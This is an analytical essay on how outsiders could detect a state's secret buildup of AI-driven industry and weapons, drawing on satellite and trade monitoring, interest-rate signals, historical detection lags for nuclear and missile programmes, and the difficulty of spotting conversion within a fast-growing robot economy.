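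A country that expected its buildup to end in a war might fill its oil tanks first. Satellites can measure oil stocks because many large tanks have roofs that float on the oil. The emptier the tank, the longer the shadow its wall casts onto the roof inside. The length of that shadow divided by the length of the tank's shadow on the ground is the fraction of the tank that is empty. If a tank 80 metres across and 20 metres high has an inner shadow of 6 metres and an outer one of 20, it is 70 percent full and contains about 440,000 barrels.

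Customs data allow a different check, which economists call mirror statistics. If Germany reports selling $100 million of machine tools to a country that reports buying only $60 million, somebody has misdescribed the goods, misstated their value or sent them elsewhere. Small gaps are normal because import figures usually include freight and insurance, and goods that pass through a hub such as Hong Kong may appear under the wrong country.

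| Source | What it measures | Usual delay | How a builder can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship tracking | Position, route and load | Minutes to hours | Switch off the transmitter, broadcast a false position, transfer cargo at sea |
| Oil tank images | Oil in floating-roof tanks | Days | Store oil underground or under fixed roofs |
| Mirror statistics | Gaps between two countries' trade records | One month to a year or more | Use a false product code, ship through a third country, stop publishing |
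| Company filings | Sales, orders, investment and large customers | One to five months | Buy through private firms or classified contracts |

Some of these tricks are suspicious in themselves. Radar satellites can spot a ship that has stopped transmitting, and when a government stops publishing its trade figures, as Russia did with its detailed figures in 2022, its trading partners can still publish theirs. Company filings are easier to get around, because American companies have to report that a customer accounts for 10 percent or more of their revenue but don't have to name it. Shipping and customs data are most useful for detecting a builder that imports bulk materials.

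### What interest rates might reveal

Interest rates could in principle give a much broader warning, because they depend on what investors expect to happen to the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). If people expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill everyone, they have less reason to save now. Borrowers would then have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract lenders.

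A standard textbook formula shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to unequal consumption × growth) + yearly risk of extinction

If impatience is 1 percent and the aversion factor is 1, the formula gives a real interest rate of 3 percent with growth of 2 percent and no extinction risk. The rate rises to 11 percent if investors expect growth of 10 percent, or if they expect growth to stay at 2 percent but see an 8 percent chance of extinction every year. The size of the rise therefore doesn't reveal whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe, but the rise should be easy to see in either case.

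In their post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

The main reply is that investors who expect transformative AI soon have no good way to profit from it. Their money would be tied up until the bet paid off, and by then they would be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly mattered. Spending more now would make more sense, but no single investor can spend enough to move world interest rates. This objection is strong for bets that pay only when transformative AI arrives. It is weaker for a bet on falling bond prices, which pays as soon as other investors change their minds, though an investor who is years too early could run out of money first.

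Another objection is that the formula assumes an additional dollar matters less to people as they get richer, which may not hold if AI creates new things that people badly want to buy. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks this makes it impossible to read investors' beliefs directly from interest rates, but still counts low rates as evidence that most investors don't expect artificial general intelligence soon.

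Long-term US government bond yields have so far fallen around major AI releases, although the theory predicts a rise. Andrews and Farboodi's *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025) found that yields typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around releases in 2023 and 2024. Their later study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), covers 30 releases up to December 2025. It found that yields stayed lower for weeks, and that the falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast.

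A fall in yields would usually be taken to mean that investors had lowered their expectations of growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether that is the full explanation, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves think that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously. As long as economists disagree about whether a fall in yields is good or bad news for AI, a government can hardly use one as an alarm. All 30 releases were also public. If a laboratory kept its best model secret, investors could not react to it unless somebody leaked the information or traded on it.

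## How long secret weapons programmes stayed hidden

Satellites, purchases and prices can all reveal a buildup, but a warning helps only if it comes early. Secret weapons programmes are the best evidence of how early it usually comes. Governments have hidden nuclear work from one another since the 1940s, and enough of the files are now open to compare the date work began with the date a foreign intelligence service first had evidence of it.

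### Ten nuclear projects

A project counts as detected in the table once a foreign intelligence service had evidence of it, even if analysts did not yet understand that evidence. For the Soviet Union, China, South Africa, Iraq and Libya, the lag is measured from when the state committed to the programme. For the other five projects, it is measured from the start of construction of a particular plant. Some dates are approximate, and intelligence services keep many discoveries secret, so most of the lags could be wrong by a year.

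| Project | Begun | First evidence abroad | Lag (years) | Publicly known | How outsiders found it | Stage at first evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | August 1945 | December 1946 | 1.3 | September 1949 | Report from a German chemical engineer | First small reactor about to start |
| Israel's Dimona reactor | Early 1958 | 1958 | 0.5 | December 1960 | U-2 photographs | Early construction |
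| Chinese bomb | January 1955 | September 1959 | 4.7 | October 1964 | U-2 photographs | Enrichment plant half built |
| South African bomb | 1974 | July 1977 | 3 | March 1993 | Soviet satellite | Test site nearly ready, no bomb |
| Iraq's magnetic enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | 1991 | Defector, then inspectors after a war | First machines running |
| Libyan centrifuges | July 1995 | 2000 | 5 | December 2003 | Agents inside the Khan network | A few test machines |
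| Syrian reactor | 2001 | 2005 | 4 | April 2008 | Reports of North Korean help, then photographs | Outer building up |
| Iran's Natanz plant | 2001 | Mid-2002 | 1.5 | August 2002 | Exile group's announcement, perhaps intelligence services earlier | Halls half built |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 | 2007 | 1 | September 2009 | Intelligence services, methods secret | Tunnelling |
| North Korea's Yongbyon enrichment plant | April 2009 | November 2010 | 1.6 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors | About 2,000 centrifuges in place |

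The median lag is 2.3 years. Lags range from about six months to nine years, and the middle half fall between 1.3 and 4.7 years. The public usually found out much later, with a median lag of about five and a half years.

Outsiders found the five single plants after a median of 1.5 years and the five programmes after a median of 4.7 years. Part of the difference comes from the choice of starting date. If the count starts when Iran began its centrifuge research in 1985, Natanz took outsiders 17 years to find. But building sites are also easier to find than laboratories, which is encouraging for efforts to detect a buildup of factories.

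How much warning a detection lag leaves depends on how long the builder needs. By the time a foreign intelligence service had evidence, Israel had used about 6 percent of the time it would need to build its first bomb, the Soviet Union 33 percent, China 48 percent and South Africa 60 percent. The median, about 40 percent, is close to the 14 months out of 36 in the earlier worked example. All four states finished their bombs even though outsiders had evidence beforehand.

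### Evidence that analysts misread

American U-2 spy planes photographed the Dimona site about six months after digging began. Israel described it as a textile plant, among other things, and Washington did not conclude that it was a reactor until late 1960, more than two years after the photographs. A CIA review the next month found that analysts could have recognised it earlier. They had tended to discount the rumours because they doubted that Israel could build a reactor without help from the United States or its allies.

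In the Soviet case, the engineer reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which the Soviet Union needed to produce uranium metal. According to Burr (2009), who edited declassified files on the subject, the CIA office that wrote the estimates failed to consider this intelligence. The office gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and thought mid-1950 barely possible.

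The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive dust on its filters. This was the 112th alert from a detection system that had been running routinely only since that spring, and the previous 111 had natural causes such as earthquakes. After weeks of laboratory work, President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, the CIA had issued a paper repeating its estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

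The government had decided two years earlier to look for one specific signature, and it detected that signature within days of the test. Analysts had tried to predict the test from scattered information about calcium, railway shipments and scientists, and they were wrong by almost four years.

Iraq shows that confident intelligence assessments can be wrong. The Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013), a collection of US intelligence papers, includes a 1979 report that found "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on nuclear weapons, though its analysts suspected as much. In April 1991, just after the Gulf War, the Defense Intelligence Agency's head of nuclear intelligence told Congress that American knowledge of the programme had been "good at the strategic level". Within months, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, large magnetic separators of a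 kind that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned, and that few analysts had thought anyone would use again.

In *Misestimation* (2014), Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared US estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with what the programmes had achieved. They report that US agencies overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'. Officials therefore can't correct the estimates by always assuming that a rival is further along than estimated. That assumption would have helped with the Soviet Union in 1949, but it would have made the error worse with Libya, which the agencies expected to have a bomb years before it could have built one.

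### States that hid, and inspectors who looked

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang sorts states by how they pursued nuclear weapons. Hedgers develop the ability to build a bomb without committing to build one. Sprinters, such as the Soviet Union and China, go as fast as they can because they are strong enough not to fear an attack. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were each sheltered by a major power that knew or suspected what they were doing and protected them from the consequences. The remaining states hid their programmes, and in Narang's account only one of them, South Africa, ended up with nuclear weapons.

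Even South Africa's programme was only partly hidden. In August 1977 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter that Soviet satellites had detected what looked like a test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites photographed it within days, and international pressure followed. By mid-1978, US analysts were convinced that the site was for nuclear tests but could not say how far the programme had got. South Africa built six bombs during the 1980s without a test and admitted to them in 1993.

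Narang's result suggests that a weak state is unlikely to succeed by hiding its programme. It is less reassuring about strong states, because those in his sample did not depend on secrecy. A country far ahead in AI would probably look more like a sprinter, or like a protector deciding whether to shelter another state.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well verification worked under three kinds of agreement, covering the spread of nuclear weapons, US and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure, but the weaker systems before it did fail. The IAEA's older safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea.

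Those states had found a gap that the negotiators left on purpose. Baker cites experts who think the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and considered wide-ranging inspections politically impossible. Iraq ran part of its calutron programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting.

The stronger rules that followed, under the 1997 protocol, have a clean record mostly because they are "nearly untested", in Baker's words. He knows of no state that tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the rules applied to it. The one partial test is Iran, where inspectors found traces of undeclared uranium work, but nobody outside Iran knows how long after the work they found them. Assessments are also slow. For 2021, the IAEA had still not finished assessing whether 60 of the 132 countries under the stronger rules had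 secret activities. It also has no comparably thorough method of its own for finding secret sites. Baker judges that tips from national intelligence agencies appear to be irreplaceable, so the inspectors mostly confirm what spies and satellites have already noticed.

Baker's finding on nuclear tests may need revising. He reported no clear case of a test-ban violation, and the worldwide sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But in February 2026 the United States accused China of testing in secret and hiding the evidence (Trevithick, 2026, *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*). A CNN story carried by KEYT traces part of the accusation to a test in 2020. If the accusation is right, the public did not learn of that test for more than five years.

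### Missile fields and weapons sites

Missile projects are a better model for a large buildup than a single laboratory, because they take up more land. The dates below are those of the earliest evidence or report that has become public. Intelligence services probably knew about the Chinese projects sooner.

| Project | Begun | First known evidence or report | Lag | How outsiders found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
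| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Mid-September 1962, when the first ballistic missiles arrived | 14 October 1962 | One month | U-2 photographs |
| Russian cruise missile banned by treaty | 2008, first flight tests | Late 2011 | About three years | US intelligence; public accusation in 2014 |
| Chinese silo field near Yumen | About March 2020 | June 2021 | 15 months | Independent analysts with commercial satellite images |
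| Chinese silo field near Hami | About March 2021 | July 2021 | Four to five months | Independent analysts with commercial satellite images |
| Rebuilding of weapons sites in Sichuan | About 2019 | December 2025 | More than six years | Satellite images and government documents |

The Yumen field had about 120 silos, set roughly three kilometres apart in a desert grid. Decker Eveleth, a graduate student, found it by searching commercial images for the inflatable domes that Chinese crews had put up over silos at a known training area. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported the Hami field a few weeks later, and analysts found a third in Inner Mongolia that August. The US military command responsible for nuclear weapons responded that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along.

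These searches worked because the analysts knew what a Chinese silo looks like under construction. In Sichuan they also knew where to look, because the CIA had long known about the weapons base there, but they found it much harder to establish what was happening inside. CNN's investigation, which the Washington broadcaster WTOP carried in Spanish as *Mientras los acuerdos de desarme se desmoronan, China expande en secreto* (2026), begins in 2022, when three villagers asked officials why the government was taking their land and the officials told them it was a state secret.

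CNN used more than 50 satellite images and dozens of government documents to identify new buildings where a village stood and, nearby, a reinforced dome of about 3,350 square metres built in less than five years. The dome has radiation monitors, blast doors and a tall ventilation stack, which experts take as signs that it will hold uranium or plutonium. Workers still seem to be fitting it out. Jeffrey Lewis, one of the specialists who reviewed the findings, expects the complex to produce much more once finished, but he also compared the building to an inkblot test for people's worst fears about China.

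China had been rebuilding its nuclear warhead plants for years before the work drew much public attention. Analysts date the new investment from about 2019, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a February 2026 New York Times report. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China expands nuclear warhead manufacturing capacity, research finds* (December 2025) had already described an overhaul of secret component plants.

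China hid the location of a reactor in Sichuan for longer than that. In June 1988, Danny Stillman, the head of technical intelligence at Los Alamos National Laboratory, asked a visiting Chinese physicist whether China had a burst reactor, a device that imitates the radiation from a nuclear explosion. The visitor said "Of course" and pointed to a spot in the mountains well to the west of the sites Stillman knew about. When Stillman went there in 1990, he learned that an earlier burst reactor had started up 14 years before (Reed 2008, *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*). American analysts had assumed that China had such a reactor but had looked for it in the wrong place.

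China's nuclear buildup has been detected, but its purpose is still disputed. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and many in Washington see a sprint to match the United States. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that Beijing has always sized its force according to which country it regards as its main adversary, and that the adversary has changed. Soon after the silos were discovered, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) suggested that they might appeal to China because it is unusually good at large-scale construction and manufacturing. An industrial power can build in the open, and quickly enough that the work continues while outsiders debate its motives.

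### Why centrifuge plants are hard to see

Centrifuges use far less electricity than the gaseous-diffusion plant whose power supply Charles Reeves worked out for the CIA, because each centrifuge stage enriches uranium much more than a diffusion stage does.

Diffusion works because molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they pass through a porous barrier slightly more often. One pass can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most 1.0043. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 means raising that ratio by a factor of about 1,260, which takes at least 1,660 passes, and a real plant needs about twice as many. Compressors have to push the gas through every barrier, which uses electricity and produces heat. A simple centrifuge that raises the ratio by a factor of 1.3 would reduce the minimum to 27 steps.

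The saving in power is just as large. By Cochran's figure, producing ten of the IAEA's significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a year takes about 54,000 separative work units. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* estimates what a centrifuge plant of that size would need. The diffusion figures below assume about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, typical of the old plants.

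| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum steps from natural uranium to 90 percent | 1,660 | 27 |
| Electricity for ten significant quantities a year | About 15 MW | About 0.3 MW |
| Buildings | Very large, with heavy cooling | About 10,000 square metres |
| Uranium escaping in normal operation | Much larger | Can be extremely low |

A load of 0.3 MW is far below the roughly 10 MW at which computing sites begin to stand out in satellite images. By contrast, a reactor making ten significant quantities of plutonium a year would give off about 250 MW of heat, and the National Academies considers such a reactor practically impossible to hide.

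The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that small teams with ordinary workshops can build simple centrifuges, so a state content with a basic design may not need the foreign parts that gave Libya away. A plant using such centrifuges would give off little heat, draw little power and leave few purchase records, so outsiders would lose three of the signatures they had relied on.

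The four centrifuge projects in the first table came to light after one to five years, no later than the rest, but through different kinds of clues. An exile group announced Natanz, agents inside the supply network exposed Libya's project, and North Korea itself revealed the centrifuges at Yongbyon, which it had installed in an existing building at a site that satellites had watched for decades. How Western services found Fordow is still secret. There is no public evidence that heat or electricity use gave away any of the four projects.

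Satellite images can reveal large centrifuge plants but not their purpose. Beijing does not release figures for China's enrichment capacity, so Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, estimates it plant by plant from satellite images and Chinese publications. He puts it at 15.4 million separative work units a year by the end of 2026, about double the 2020 level. He concludes that power stations do not explain all of the growth and that some of it is probably for weapons, but he has to infer this from timing and from a comparison of supply with civilian demand. Diverting 1 percent of that capacity would yield enough for about 28 significant quantities a year, and a diversion that small is well within the error of any estimate made from overhead images.

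### The programmes nobody found

The median of 2.3 years is probably too low, because the list leaves out projects that are still secret. If two more projects like those in the first table have never come to light, and their lags are counted as longer than any known one, the median rises to 3.5 years. With five hidden projects, it would be 4.7 years, about twice the original figure. Recent projects are especially likely to be missing, because outsiders have had less time to find them.

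Baker gives two reasons to think that few completed bomb programmes remain unknown. States want nuclear weapons for deterrence and prestige, and a bomb that nobody knows about provides neither. Secrets also tend to come out when governments or their interests change, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. The first reason is weaker for a builder that wants to surprise its rivals, because it would gain nothing from revealing the project before it was ready. The second kind of disclosure is little help as a warning, since South Africa disclosed its programme only after it had dismantled its bombs.

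Another bias, in the opposite direction, makes the publicly known lags too long, because intelligence services often know more than they publish. In 2008 the CIA was still withholding documents about the 1949 Soviet nuclear test.

Most of the builders were also poor or politically isolated. Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea needed foreign equipment or expertise, and all four faced hostile intelligence services with far larger budgets. A state that leads in AI would have its own suppliers, good counterintelligence and the money to build decoys. The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The United States kept it secret from Germany and Japan until the bombs fell, but according to the National Academies, Soviet spies had by then learned its outlines and many technical details.

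Intelligence collection has improved since then. The median lag is 3 years for the five projects that began before 1990 and 1.6 years for the five that began later. Satellites cover far more ground than U-2 flights did, and the discovery of the silo fields is evidence that a student can now do some of the work of an intelligence agency. But four of the five later projects are single plants and four of the earlier ones are whole programmes, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. States have also learned from earlier discoveries, which is one reason Iran put Fordow inside a mountain.

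### What carries over to an industrial buildup

Pimpale's estimate, the only one published for AI-driven force, is two to five years for a first-strike capability. At the median lag in the historical record, 2.3 years or about 28 months, a builder that needed two years would finish four months before outsiders had any evidence. If it needed five years, outsiders would have 32 months left. Recognition, decision and action took 19 months in the earlier example, which would leave a margin of 13 months.

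A project with thousands of interceptors would be much bigger than any of the ten in the first table, so outsiders should find it sooner. The silo fields are closer to it in size. If the builder takes two years and analysts take 15 months to report the project, as they did at Yumen, only 9 months remain for a response, less than half the time needed. If analysts are as quick as they were at Hami, there is roughly no time to spare. Detecting large construction quickly therefore can't make up for a slow response when the builder is also fast.

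Larger programmes should also have more people who might talk. South Africa's weapons programme reportedly employed 1,000 people in total and never more than 300 at once. If each person who understood a project had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, a project understood by 300 people would have a 26 percent chance of exposure each year, and one understood by 10,000 would almost certainly be exposed within a year. If machines did most of the work and only 20 people knew, the chance would be 2 percent a year. But governments can keep large projects hidden by telling most workers very little. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for instance, employed tens of thousands of people and continued for years after the 1972 treaty that banned it.

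Secret nuclear programmes were also much easier to detect because processing uranium and plutonium releases particles that have no innocent explanation. Inspectors can find these by wiping a wall with filter paper. Plutonium work releases krypton-85, a gas so hard to contain that an air sampler could detect it more than 100 kilometres downwind of even a small plant in stable weather, according to a 1999 IAEA study cited by the National Academies. Robots, drones and interceptors leave no such residue, so wall samples from a drone factory would reveal only work with metal and plastic.

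Nearly every country has promised not to build nuclear weapons and must declare its nuclear material. An undeclared enrichment plant is therefore evidence of wrongdoing as soon as somebody finds it, whatever its owner says it is for. No treaty requires governments to declare robot factories, and most governments would welcome more of them.

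## Buildup hidden inside a growing economy

A country could openly build a hundred robot factories without breaking any treaty. Rivals would find all of them through satellite images and trade records, but might still not see a threat because nothing in that evidence looked military. This is the first difficulty for the third premise, that outsiders read the evidence correctly.

A builder can hide a site or only its purpose. The Soviet Union hid a site by putting a plutonium complex inside a mountain, which took years of digging. To hide only the purpose, a builder can work in plain view and give a civilian explanation, which may even be mostly true. Israel tried this at Dimona by calling a reactor a textile plant, but a reactor soon stops looking like one. A military drone plant can pass for a civilian one indefinitely, and data centres have the same advantage. The researchers Lennart Heim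 and Konstantin Pilz, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a data centre. The images reveal even less about what the chips are computing.

Dual-use capacity is industry that can serve both civilian and military customers, such as a factory that makes electric motors. Latent capacity is the weapons output a country could reach by converting its civilian industry, and it depends on how much time the country has to convert. A country can have a large latent capacity without any secret factories or any plan to use it.

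### How fast a robot economy could grow

Civilian industry would be a much better hiding place if it were growing explosively. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why it might. Today, adding machines eventually stops being worthwhile because there aren't enough people to run them. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, industry could mine its own materials and build its own robots, factories and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the main obstacles are control, which better AI could solve, and cost, which tends to fall as production rises. The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, a drop of roughly a quarter for each doubling of capacity.

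MacAskill and Moorhouse expect output to double every few years or even every few months. They don't claim to know the peak rate, but they think growth could be faster still, since bacteria and other living things copy themselves within days or less.

A single robot's earnings suggest even faster growth. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing people paid $30 an hour. It earns $720 a day and pays for itself in six weeks. If the owner spent all the earnings on more robots, a fleet of 1,000 would grow to more than 400,000 in a year.

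No robot stock could grow like that for long. Each robot also needs a workplace, tools, metal and electricity, and the wage it replaces would fall as robots multiplied. Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, therefore calculates how quickly a whole economy could copy itself. He uses input-output tables, official statistics on what each industry buys from every other, along with data on the buildings and equipment each industry needs. His longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the complications one at a time. These doubling times follow from its growth rates:

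| Assumption added | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Even if robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the second row would rise only to 2.1 years with plants running as they do today. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, also estimate a doubling time of about a year under full automation. These calculations assume that AI and robots can already do every job in production, and include no further new technology.

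The beginning would be slower because there are few autonomous robots today and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

There are several reasons to expect slower growth than this. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that nobody should be highly confident in explosive growth, because it is unclear how strictly governments would regulate AI and how quickly it could take over jobs. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth, but he thinks a country that banned the robots would see a less cautious neighbour get rich. He also argues that if machines could do all but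 one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow about twenty-fold before labour ran short. That works only if those workers can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if it is something like repairing chipmaking equipment.

Automation would also change what the economy makes. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output, basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. In a robot boom, every participating country would move resources from consumer goods into steel, machine tools and new factories, a shift that would normally make an analyst suspect a rival of preparing for war. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers, so a secret programme's purchases would not stand out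 amid the general shortage.

The boom could even make a secret arsenal unnecessary. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start out equal and can both grow at 0.8 a year, which means doubling in about ten months. One reinvests everything and the other half, and after two years the first produces twice as much as the second. The summary of Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having double a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. That is a bold extrapolation, but if it is even roughly right, rivals who wanted to prevent such dominance would have to object to how much a country saves and invests.

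### How large the civilian background already is

Spending on data centres is already large enough to hide a secret buildup. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, at least $80 billion more than the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. A secret programme of that size would be less than half of the increase in these companies' published plans since January.

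Electricity forecasts leave even more room for a hidden buildup. Data centres use 4 to 5 percent of American electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute expects 9 to 17 percent by 2030. The United States uses about 480 gigawatts on average, so the gap between the low and high forecasts is about 38 gigawatts at today's consumption. By comparison, Amazon's site in Indiana, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, has about one gigawatt of computing equipment.

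Industrial robots are also numerous, but their numbers have grown steadily. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million in use, more than 600,000 of them installed in 2025. China installed 354,000 that year and the United States about 38,500. The number in use grew by 9 percent in 2025, a rate that doubles it in about eight years. If it began to double every year or two, observers would notice, although they might not agree on the purpose of the buildup.

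Humanoid robots are still rare, and nobody seems to know how many there are. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) collects three counts for the first half of 2026, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) gives a fourth.

| Who counted | Humanoid robots shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
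| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| A Chinese industry alliance | More than 30,000 by Chinese companies alone |
| The head of a Chinese industry body | More than 40,000 from China, or 97 percent of the world total |

The highest and lowest counts differ by more than 20,000 robots, even though companies sell these machines openly and have good reason to publicize their sales. The largest maker, AgiBot, shipped 9,700 in those months and claims 43.1 percent of the world market, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That share fits Counterpoint's total, but on the highest count AgiBot's share would be about 24 percent. A government could set aside 10,000 humanoids for its army without being noticed, because the market researchers' counts already differ by more than that.

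Few of these humanoid robots do much useful work yet. Carmakers that test humanoids usually use fewer than ten, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian summary of industry figures. The earlier comparison with the precision-gear market suggests that a secret order for a million humanoids would stand out today. It would stand out less each year if the civilian market grew as its promoters expect.

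### Why most alarms would be false

When a country opens many ordinary plants, even good monitoring also produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a country opens 10,000 plants in a year and 10 of them serve a secret buildup. A monitoring programme flags 90 percent of the secret plants and, by mistake, 2 percent of the ordinary ones. That gives 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 4 percent of alarms are real. A minister who reads that the system is "90 percent accurate" could easily think that 90 percent of alarms are real.

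A second source of evidence helps a great deal if its mistakes have different causes. Suppose analysts check the flagged plants against a second source with the same error rates, such as reports from people inside the supply chain. That source would also flag about 8 of the 9 secret plants, but only 4 of the 200 ordinary ones.

| Evidence | Secret plants flagged | Ordinary plants flagged | Alarms that are real |
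|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 9 | 200 | 4 percent |
| Two independent sources agree | 8 | 4 | 67 percent |
| Two sources agree but share half of the false alarms | 8 | 100 | 7 percent |

As the last row shows, two sources that agree may not be independent, because the same innocent facts can mislead both. Satellite analysts might flag a plant because it has high fences and few cars outside, and an informant might report it because security is strict and hardly anyone works there. Both would be wrong if the company were only running an automated plant and guarding its trade secrets.

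Growth makes the problem worse. If the number of new plants doubles to 20,000 and the number of secret ones stays at 10, the share of one source's alarms that are real falls from 4 to about 2 percent. A secret programme therefore becomes harder to detect each year if its size stays fixed, but not if it grows with the economy.

A list of flagged plants is still useful when only 4 percent of them are secret weapons plants, provided inspectors can visit the sites. A team that checked the 209 flagged plants in random order would reach its first secret one after 21 visits on average, or about four weeks at five visits a week. Checking all 209 would take about ten months. But inspectors would need permission to enter commercial plants in a rival country, which no existing treaty gives them for robot factories, and they would need to be able to recognise a weapons plant. Without access, analysts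 would know only that each flagged plant has about a 4 percent chance of being a secret one. The error rates here are invented, and real ones for judging a plant's purpose could be much worse. The CIA misjudged the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes even though it had samples.

### Converting civilian plants to weapons

This monitoring doesn't help if the secret plants don't exist yet. A government can let civilian industry grow and convert part of it later, so inspectors who visit every plant before the conversion will find nothing wrong.

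American carmakers did this in the open during the Second World War. In January 1942, weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, General Motors set up a division to build naval aircraft in five of its East Coast plants. The aircraft company Grumman supplied the designs and complete aircraft held together by temporary screws, so that car workers could take them apart and see how the pieces fitted. The first Wildcat fighter flew at the end of August, about seven months after the work began. The first Avenger torpedo bomber followed in November, but large numbers came only in 1943. By the end of the war the division had built about 13,000 aircraft.

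Seven months is much shorter than the 19 months that outsiders in the earlier worked example took to believe the evidence, decide what to do and act. With that lag, outsiders who learned of the conversion on its first day would still have responded a year after the first aircraft, when mass production was well under way.

A leader in AI might convert factories to weapons production faster than General Motors, which had to retrain its workers. It could design the weapons in advance, simulate the production line and send new instructions to every robot at once. But the robots would still need the right moulds, cutting tools and test equipment. Military high explosives and rocket propellant are a better bottleneck for outsiders to watch, because civilian demand for them is small compared with what a large war needs. Mining companies use huge quantities of explosives, but mostly cheap ammonium-nitrate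 blasting agents. Outsiders may not see a motor plant switch to supplying military drones, but they could watch for the increase in explosives production needed to arm them.

Outsiders can at least estimate how large a rival's latent capacity is. Binder recounts that American planners took up input-output analysis after the Second World War to study how quickly industry could return to making arms. Its inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, had used it in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. But the method needs current data, and the latest detailed American tables cover 2017. If an economy doubled every year, tables nine years old would describe an economy about 500 times smaller than the current one.

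Large conversions also cause shortages of consumer goods. When the US government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, people who wanted a new car noticed. A partial conversion in a fast-growing economy might cause no noticeable shortage. If output doubles every year, it grows by 5 percent in less than four weeks, so a government could divert 5 percent of its plants and the supply of consumer goods would recover within a month.

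Diverting a small share of civilian production to weapons could be enough. A million humanoid robots of 60 kilograms each weigh as much as 30 million drones of two kilograms. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine insect-sized armed drones, one for every person on Earth, which would all fit in a single large aircraft hangar. They think such drones could "potentially be built quickly and secretively". Nobody has built anything like them at that scale, but if somebody could, the size of the civilian economy would hardly affect whether the buildup could be hidden.

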